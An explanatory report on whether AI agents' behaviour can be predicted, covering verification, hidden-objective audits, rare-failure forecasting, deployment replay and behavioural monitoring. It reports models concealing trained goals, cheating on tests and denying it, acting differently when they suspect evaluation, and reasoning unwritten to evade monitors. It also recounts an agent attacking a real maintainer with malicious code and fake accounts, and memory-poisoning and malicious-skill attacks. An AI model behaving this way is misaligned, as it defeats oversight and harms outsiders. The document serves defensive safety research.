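For example, a very small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one unit that computes y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The expression 2x₁ − x₂ always lies between −1 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 2 for every permitted input. Suppose the next layer computes z = y − 2x₁. A quick verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity would calculate that z lies between −2 and 2, because y and 2x₁ both lie between 0 and 2. In fact z equals max(−2x₁, −x₂), which lies between −1 and 0. The verifier's range is too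 wide because it ignores how y depends on x₁. The verifier is sound, but it could not certify the true rule z ≤ 1, and in a deep network this imprecision can accumulate from layer to layer.

An exact verifier can treat each unit's zero and positive outputs as separate cases, so a network with n units may have 2ⁿ combinations to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete, but their solver could skip enough combinations to handle networks of 300 units from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They checked, for example, that a particular output stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later tools have proved statements about how image classifiers with over a hundred million weights respond to very small changes to a given picture.

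Language models can have hundreds of times as many weights, but size is only part of the difficulty. The shop could let X be all courier's notes of up to 200 tokens and Y be "the next token does not begin a refund call". With a vocabulary of 100,000, X would contain about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ notes. A proof that Y holds for all of them would be valuable, but it would cover only one query with one surrounding context, whereas R1 concerns the sum of many calls. R2 would be harder still, because nobody knows how to write "no personal data" as a condition on the network's numbers. The aviation engineers had an easier task because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

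Inspecting a model's weights may not reveal deliberate sabotage. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Looking for a hidden goal

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. This might in principle let an inspector recognise a bad tendency before it appears in the network's behaviour. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it.

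Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting the supposed biases of the program that rated its answers, and to keep this goal secret. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover it.

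This was only partly a success for static inspection. One important interpretability tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a model's activations into features that a person can often name. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes a text, so they don't exist until somebody runs it. A team could search the training data without running the model under audit, and find documents that described the biases the model had learned to exploit.

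AI agents can also play the game. In 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further process pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability and data search mattered most to the agent's success. In one attempt, it used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability.

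Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained each into a model with 70 billion weights, once with example conversations and once with documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

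With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and with the weaker training against confession, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. Even when a sparse autoencoder displayed the right clue, such as features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent could still fail to draw the conclusion.

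All of these tools require running the model, so none of the 58% came from inspecting the weights alone. The test also cannot show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing, because the investigators knew that each model had a planted behaviour and always had to name ten candidates. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because narrow training like this tends to leave unusually clear traces inside a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out.

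The most useful static evidence for an outside auditor may therefore be the training data, which developers rarely hand over. It shows what someone tried to teach the model, but doesn't establish how the model will respond to a particular customer.

### Limits and likelihoods

Static inspection is far better at establishing limits on what an agent can do than at predicting what it will do within those limits. A proof about permissions or a workflow graph covers every output the model could produce, so it does not require interpreting the model's weights. Predicting behaviour requires knowing which outputs the model will produce, and those depend on weights that nobody can read and on messages that have not yet arrived.

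The bound may be loose. If the shop deals with 2,000 customers a day, an agent that obeys R1 could still pay out a million euros in a day. The shop could add a daily limit of 3,000 euros on all refunds, and an inspector could confirm from the harness code that no combination of messages and model outputs can exceed it. The new limit would also block legitimate refunds when many customers claim them at once, such as the day after a storm, so the shop has to roughly estimate how many refunds to expect when setting it.

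Within the limit, the agent might refund the customer with the broken kettle, or refuse her and pay someone with a more moving story. The same permissions and graph allow both traces. Estimating how often each would happen requires running the agent.

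## Do tests before release predict what an AI agent does afterwards?

Testing an agent before release is a form of emulation, in which the shop counts how often the agent breaks a rule. The count can be a poor guide to what happens after release because the service will handle far more requests than any test contains, and real customers will write things the testers did not think of. The agent may also recognise the test and behave differently.

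### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose each run breaks the rule with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that all n runs are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result is very unlikely if p is large, so a tester who gets one can reject large values of p. At 95% confidence, the tester rejects every p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

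(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

An agent that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.1%. If people use it a million times a day, it could fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

This is an upper limit, and the agent may never fail at all. But an agent that fails once in 3,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing the same test, and it would fail about 333 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. The shop deals with only 2,000 customers a day, so 3,000 clean runs put its limit at about two failures a day.

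Three thousand test runs often provide less information than 3,000 separate situations would. If the testers wrote 30 customer stories and ran each one 100 times, they learned a lot about the model's randomness but sampled only 30 situations. An agent that always fails in some situations and never in others could pass every test and still fail in up to about 3/30, or 10%, of situations after release. If whoever checks the traces notices only half of the violations, that limit doubles to about 20%.

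R1 limits refunds over a whole day, so each test run would have to simulate a full day of business. After 300 simulated days without a violation, the agent could still break R1 on 1% of days, or three or four times a year.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Two test queries can both produce harmless responses even though one was much more likely to produce a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that did not appear in testing. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. When the unwanted behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to produce that output. Otherwise they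 sample many outputs for the same query and count how many show the behaviour.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these probabilities get as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, the score of Q(n) rises linearly with ln n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

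The forecast can rise surprisingly fast. In this invented example, −ln Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold, which is a straight line in terms of ψ:

| n | Q(n), exceeded by one query in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million |
| 1,000 | e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | e⁻⁴, about one in 55 |
| 100,000 | e⁻², about one in 7 |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 similar queries, the worst one would produce the unwanted behaviour about one in seven times it was run.

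Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of query-set sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is coarse, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it is much better than a clean test result alone. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

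They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers such as avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had raised that probability above 0.5. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what an agent does with real tools.

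Better estimates of small probabilities would improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. A tester who samples at random would need about a billion outputs to see a one-in-a-billion event once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that directs the sampling towards the rare event. The method works on the model's activations instead of on text, which is hard to search in small steps because it can change only in whole tokens. Its estimates could serve as inputs to the forecasts.

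Neither method solves the shop's problem completely. An agent may break a rule only after many steps, and the probability that it does so depends on tool results and customers' replies as well as on the model. Jones and colleagues forecast single responses. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, and did not study what happens when the sources differ.

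### When the environment changes

An observer could try to predict what an agent will do in a new environment by inferring its goals and beliefs from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how far this can succeed under assumptions that make the observer's task easy. The agent has a *world model*, a set of assumptions about what causes what, and always makes the best decision according to that model for a goal the observer knows. The observer also knows how often each outcome followed each decision in the old environment, and that the agent's world model predicts those outcomes correctly. One thing in the environment then changes, and the observer tries to rule out at least one decision the agent might make.

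Suppose the shop's agent answers each complaint with either a refund or a replacement, and its goal is to satisfy as many customers as possible. So far, 40% of customers have attached a photo of the damage. Among these, refunds satisfied 90% and replacements 60%. The shop now makes photos compulsory. These figures don't establish that the agent will prefer refunds, because the other 60% of customers sent no photo when it was optional, and the record doesn't show how the agent's world model predicts they will react when they have to send one.

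The customers who already sent photos add 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12 to the expected advantage of refunds. The others could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so the total lies between −0.48 and +0.72. Two world models can therefore fit the record and still lead to opposite decisions. If 90% of customers had already been sending photos, the total would lie between 0.17 and 0.37. Refunds would then be the better choice under every world model that fits the record, and the observer could rule out replacements.

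Bellot and colleagues prove that such limits are exact when a change fixes some condition, as the photo rule does. If the calculation fails to rule out a decision, then for any given alternative, there is a world model that fits the record and would lead the agent to prefer that decision. In the photo example, the observer can't rule out any decision if half or fewer of the earlier customers sent photos, however large the difference between refunds and replacements was. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something about the customers has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the record.

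Real agents may pursue goals less consistently than this, which would make them harder to predict. The ranges widened when Bellot and colleagues allowed for an imperfect world model or imperfect choices. But their proof counts every world model that fits the record, including very strange ones. Someone who knows why customers attach photos could exclude many of these, and Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge can narrow the range.

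The shop can also handle the photo rule more simply, by testing the agent with compulsory photos before the rule takes effect. The theorem matters for changes that nobody has thought to test, such as a new kind of customer or a new fraud.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make a test more realistic by using messages from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. A grading model checks these responses for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fails serves as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader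 checks its real conversations, so the researchers can compare the actual rate with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases.

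Replay correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave gave the right direction in only 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation overstates how well replay predicts misbehaviour. Some kinds are far more common than others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones. A fairer comparison is with the naive forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Replay beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 but did no better on average. It was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the naive forecast in 8 of 11 cases, but nobody knows before release which rates will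 change that much.

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the replay software and the real service explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of the first model that had it, even though nobody was looking for it.

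A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Replay also has the problem that Bellot and colleagues describe, because people may use a new model for things they never tried with the old one. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken to cover models with substantially new abilities.

Agents are also harder to test by replaying past cases. The shop could replay last month's complaints with a new model, but if the new model asks a question where the old one paid a refund, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. If it looks up a different order, somebody has to supply a result. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agents, drawing on about 120,000 recorded runs. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time,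 a collection of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some network services. They then used a third model to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. When the simulator had all these resources, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so only 11.6% of the time.

This makes replay look feasible for agents, though simulated runs that another model classifies as real may still give the wrong failure rate. OpenAI's simulator also drew on far more records than a shop would have when it introduces its first agent.

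Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently. An outside auditor with no better data could still use WildChat to estimate the rates roughly.

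### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent may behave differently because something in its context looks like a test, just as some viruses did nothing in an antivirus laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. It warns that several properties that help people supervise AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

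The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which may not have changed how it acted. In the worst case, an agent would suspect a test in 96% of test runs and never in real use, and would never break a rule when it suspected one. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 120 without suspicion would then provide evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%, which allows up to 25,000 failures in a million uses. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, so the important question is how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

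*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, describes a small experiment in which models could cheat on a task. Some runs opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. But each model's two sets of runs differed only in that line, so the comparison is more direct evidence of an effect on behaviour than a count of how often a model mentions tests.

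*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine records of its own behavioural tests. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, the tools connected an internal sense of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of tests affects how confident the company is in that model's safety. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse these choices were than they would have been otherwise. Without that estimate, an auditor cannot correct the test results for the effect of test awareness.

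A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to attack only a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

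In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported on replays of the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They resumed the run from a summary of the model's earlier work, with simulated tools in place of the internet, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked the model directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same inconsistency. An auditor who only interviewed these models would therefore have mispredicted their behaviour.

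Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios in which an attack on outsiders was possible. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The newer Claude models had low attack rates, but they also raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

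Suspicion may not explain the whole fall in attacks. In peralice's experiment, the opening line cut cheating by a factor of about five. The same factor would reduce Mythos 5's attack rate from 60% to about 12%, but the newer Claude models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, so something else would have to explain the rest of the fall. This is only a rough guess, because a factor measured on one cheating task may not apply to attacks on outsiders.

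For GPT-6 Astra, the 32% may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, its written reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real use. Suspicion can therefore make a model's conduct look better than it would be in real use if the model concludes that someone is judging it, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

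Auditors may also find it harder to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. They mostly learn of suspicion from the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and AISI's December findings suggest that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some of the changes are happening faster than AISI expected.

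### Finding faults and making tests realistic

Defenders of testing can reply that tests find many faults even in models that may recognise they are being tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the July incident on weak security and two tendencies in its models: reasoning that is biased towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in the reports it published with earlier models.

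Testing is still worthwhile because a single violation in a realistic test proves that the agent can break the rule, and the developer can then try to fix the cause or reduce the agent's permissions. But finding many faults does not show how many remain. Anthropic's earlier warnings did not include the date, target or likelihood of the July incident.

Testers can also make their tests much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave a model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 99% to 100% of the records from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The records came from GPT-5.2, which is older than the Claude models that cause most concern. Still, the result suggests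 that much of the problem comes from how people write tests, which they can change.

Realistic tests are harder to run safely when the agent can act on the outside world. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, as it usually did in such tests, and this allowed the model to reach outsiders. AISI has since ended the practice. An agent can also reach real systems from a test that is meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs and later found the fourth in records that the search had missed.

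The shop can avoid this danger by giving its test agent a payment system that moves no money and a mail server that delivers nothing. Both must then respond as the real ones would, with the same delays and errors, or the agent may detect the difference.

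## Can harmful programs and agents be recognised by what they do?

Tests cannot show everything an agent will do after release, but its operator can keep recording its actions and search the records for signs of misconduct. Antivirus researchers developed this approach for programs whose code differed in every copy. It works when harmful programs have to do things that harmless ones rarely do. Agents are harder to judge this way because they can do harm with the same actions they use for ordinary work.

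### From a trace to a signature

Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel (2007), in *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior*, showed how to build a behavioural signature automatically. They ran a harmful program on an isolated computer and recorded its *system calls*, the requests it made to the operating system. They turned this record into a graph by linking the calls that passed data to one another. They did the same for a web browser, two email programs and three installers, and kept the parts of the harmful program's graph that appeared in none of the harmless programs' graphs.

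Their worked example is Bagle.J, an email worm that sometimes removes itself from the list of programs that Windows starts automatically. In simplified form, the trace is:

```
delete an old infection marker
open the start-up list                -> handle 7FFC4
delete the entry "ssate.exe" in 7FFC4
close 7FFC4
```

A handle is a number Windows gives a program to identify something the program has opened. The last three calls share one, so the signature links them. The first call shares no data with the others, and a later version of the worm could make it at any point, so the signature does not fix its position. The signature also omits the handle's value, which will differ in the next run, and replaces "ssate.exe" with "the program's own file name". A version with rearranged code and extra filler makes the same linked calls, so it still matches.

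Christodorescu and colleagues compared their results for 16 worm samples with descriptions by antivirus analysts. Their method found 97 of the 128 harmful behaviours the analysts had listed. It missed a compressed copy that the worm Netsky.A made of itself, because compression changed the data and hid the link between reading the file and writing the copy. Each sample also produced dozens of patterns of no security interest, such as opening more files than any of the harmless programs had. A signature from Netsky.A matched four later versions of the worm, but the researchers did not report how often their signatures would flag harmless software.

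In *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (2009), Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues described a way to link a harmful program's system calls when the program transforms the data passed between them. In the laboratory, they extracted the instructions that turned one call's output into another's input. On a user's computer, their detector applied the same instructions to the first call's output and checked whether a later call used the result. This was much faster than following data through a program's memory, although the detector still slowed one demanding task by about 40%.

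A detector using 44 signatures built from 300 samples of six malware families caught 64% of 263 other samples. It caught 92% of the 155 samples whose variant had appeared among the original 300, but only 23% of the 108 samples of other variants. The signatures therefore worked well on altered copies of known malware but missed most samples with new behaviour, even within the same six families.

The detector raised no false alarms when Kolbitsch and colleagues used five common programs, including Firefox and Notepad, for everyday tasks, though five programs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. When the researchers switched off the checks on transformed data, all five set off alarms. Harmless programs made many of the same calls as malware, but data moved differently between those calls.

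### New code, new machines

Language models have made it much easier to produce programs that serve the same purpose with different code. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork (2026) asked the AI coding tool Cursor for a short script that finds a folder of secrets, compresses it and uploads it to a server. They then had Cursor write a detection rule based on the script's text, a new version of the script that evaded the rule, another rule to catch that version, and so on. Each of the six new versions evaded every earlier rule. For instance, one built its text character by character, and another stored it in reverse.

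When Roedig and colleagues ran the scripts, all seven versions read the secret folder, ran a standard archiving program and opened a connection to the server. Each version used a different program to make the connection, but a tool that records system calls could detect it every time.

This is good evidence that rewriting a script's text does not hide its actions. It is weaker evidence that behavioural rules would stop an attacker, because Cursor was told to evade only the text rules. The behavioural rules also specified the exact folder and server port that the script used. An attacker who knew this could ask for a version that sent the data to another port or, as Roedig and colleagues acknowledge, did its own archiving. Their security tool, Falco, also checked each event separately, so it could not require that the reading come before the connection. A legitimate backup program might also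 take the same three steps.

The Cork experiment changed the code and kept the machine the same. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a 2021 study by Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, did the reverse, following identical program files across different machines. It used 7.6 million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on 5.4 million customers' computers in 2018. Each of the roughly 26,000 programs had run on at least ten machines, and about 2,400 of the programs later turned out to be malware.

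The same malware file often behaved very differently on different machines. For half of the malware programs, runs in the busiest quarter contained at least 59 more actions than runs in the quietest quarter, compared with 8 for harmless programs. An average run had about 150 recorded actions. For example, the Ramnit worm created many *mutexes* (locks that programs use to coordinate) only when it ran without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. An analyst using such a machine might include the mutexes in the worm's signature, which would then miss the worm on most other computers.

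Avllazagaj and colleagues measured how often the names in a few traces of a program reappeared when it ran on other machines. File names from a single trace appeared in 82% of the program's other runs on average, and folder paths in 77%. File names from three machines covered about 90% of runs, and adding more machines helped little. Coverage levelled off at four machines for the commands a program ran and at seven for folder paths.

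The number of actions a program took varied less over time than between machines, but the same was not true of the details of those actions. On the same computer, harmless programs mostly used the same file names from week to week, while at least half of the malware programs reused none. Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend rerunning a sample after about three weeks, because this greatly improved coverage for some malware.

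The stable parts were usually fragments of names or paths. Apart from file extensions, no complete name or path appeared in every run of a typical program. On average, though, about a quarter of a malware program's distinctive folder names appeared on every machine. One program, Glupteba, constantly changed its file names but gave one mutex the same name, h48yorbq6rm87zot, everywhere. Nobody could have identified the stable name from a single trace.

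These coverage figures are probably better than a defender would get in practice. Avllazagaj and colleagues measured behaviour that signatures could be built from, but did not test finished signatures for false alarms. They also excluded malware that produces a different file for each victim, because they could not track it across machines.

An AI agent varies in both ways, because it writes new code and works in situations that differ between customers.

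### What an agent's trace contains

A signature can match only recorded behaviour, and an agent's own log may omit the harmful part. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that tells an agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then does the work the user expected. The agent's log contains only one command, which finished without error, but the system calls show a program opening the key files and connecting to a server that is not on the approved list.

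Bühler and colleagues wrote general rules for system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys, and tested them on agents that used malicious skills. The rules detected four of five categories of attack. They raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, a shop that served 2,000 customers a day, with one run each, would get 120 false alarms.

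The rules suit a coding agent, which has little reason to open a private key. They would be less useful to the shop because its agent sends every email through the same mail service, so the system calls for a helpful reply and a leak would look nearly identical. The tool calls are more informative because they contain the recipient and the text.

Some software behaves so much like an agent that behavioural rules of any kind can misclassify it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a test of two sets of rules for finding unauthorised agents on company computers. One set found 9 of the 12 agents and the other found 10, but each also flagged 4 of 9 harmless workloads. One of the four was an ordinary command for installing software packages. The other three were programs designed to behave like agents, and they differed from real agents only in which remote service they contacted.

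### Reading an order and sending an email

Suppose the shop's agent reads order 7130, then sends an email containing the delivery address. This is good service if the email goes to the customer who placed the order, but a leak if it goes to a stranger who guessed the order number. The agent calls the same two tools in the same sequence in both cases.

Tracking how data moves between calls removed the false alarms in Kolbitsch and colleagues' test, but it doesn't help here. The agent has to copy information from the order into the email to answer the customer, so the two calls are linked in the helpful reply as well as in the leak. The link may also be hard to detect, because a model can rewrite an address as "the blue house opposite the station", whereas malware transforms data with fixed instructions that an analyst can extract.

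Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured how serious this problem is for a similar pair of actions. In the attack, somebody plants a false rule in an agent's memory, for example that it must copy certain emails to an outside "auditor". The agent later looks up the rule and emails the attacker. Leong used a memory lookup followed by an email as the attack's signature. In settings where the agent could get the attacker's address only through a recorded lookup, all 289 successful attacks that Leong examined showed this pattern.

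In tests with 13 models, the signature also flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, because agents consult their memory before writing legitimate emails too. Leong calculates that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be correct. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 sessions a day would have about 20 attacks among some 500 false alarms. Some models that never fell for the attack still produced the signature every time. An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the signature as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice.

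A check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and combining both checks still flagged 45%. Almost all of the shop's customers are also outsiders. A better check would compare the recipient with the address on the order, but this requires access to the shop's records as well as the sequence of calls.

Even this comparison can't settle every case. For example, a man might write to a shop's agent from an unfamiliar address, say he is a customer's husband, and ask for a copy of her invoice. The agent should send it if she told the shop by telephone that he could have it. But if she has left him and moved, sending it could be dangerous because it would reveal her new address. Whether the agent should send the invoice depends on what she authorised, which the agent's trace may not record.

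Reading the content helps detect many attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of an agent's tools. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that saw mainly the tool names and the lengths of the responses scored about 0.64. The main types of detector scored about 0.9 when given the text of the calls and responses, and the best reached 0.975.

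These scores depend heavily on how the researcher divides the data between training and testing. When the same tasks appeared in both, the score without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. The scores with content may also be inflated. The attacked sessions in the main dataset all came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could do fairly well by recognising that model's style. Zavrak's detector also classifies a session only after it has ended, when the email has already been sent.

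### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

*Anomaly detection* models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of misconduct, as signatures do. It mainly fails by flagging unusual but proper actions, which it can't distinguish from harmful ones, whereas signatures mainly miss new conduct, as the 23% detection rate for unfamiliar variants illustrates.

An agent can misbehave in new ways without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a web address it could cite. A signature built from earlier thefts might miss this upload because it involved no stolen passwords or hidden files. An anomaly detector could flag it because the agent had never contacted this website before. A list of approved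 websites would also have worked, without a model of normal behaviour or an example of the misconduct.

An agent's normal behaviour varies widely, even when it repeats the same task. Bühler and colleagues had agents do each of 77 tasks three times and compared the commands, files and servers they used. On a scale where 1 means the same resources in the same proportions and 0 means no resources in common, repeated runs with one model averaged 0.60. In one task, finding fabricated references in a bibliography, all three runs passed every test, but one also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, which the others never contacted. A detector trained on the other two runs would probably have flagged it.

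More examples of normal behaviour help an anomaly detector, but only to a limited extent. Avllazagaj and colleagues rebuilt AccessMiner, a detector that learns how harmless programs normally write files. When it learned from a single run of each program, it treated most other runs as anomalies. They concluded that such a detector needs many runs from many machines, including runs of obscure programs. A shop that has just introduced its agent has few traces, and a new model or prompt can make the old ones unrepresentative.

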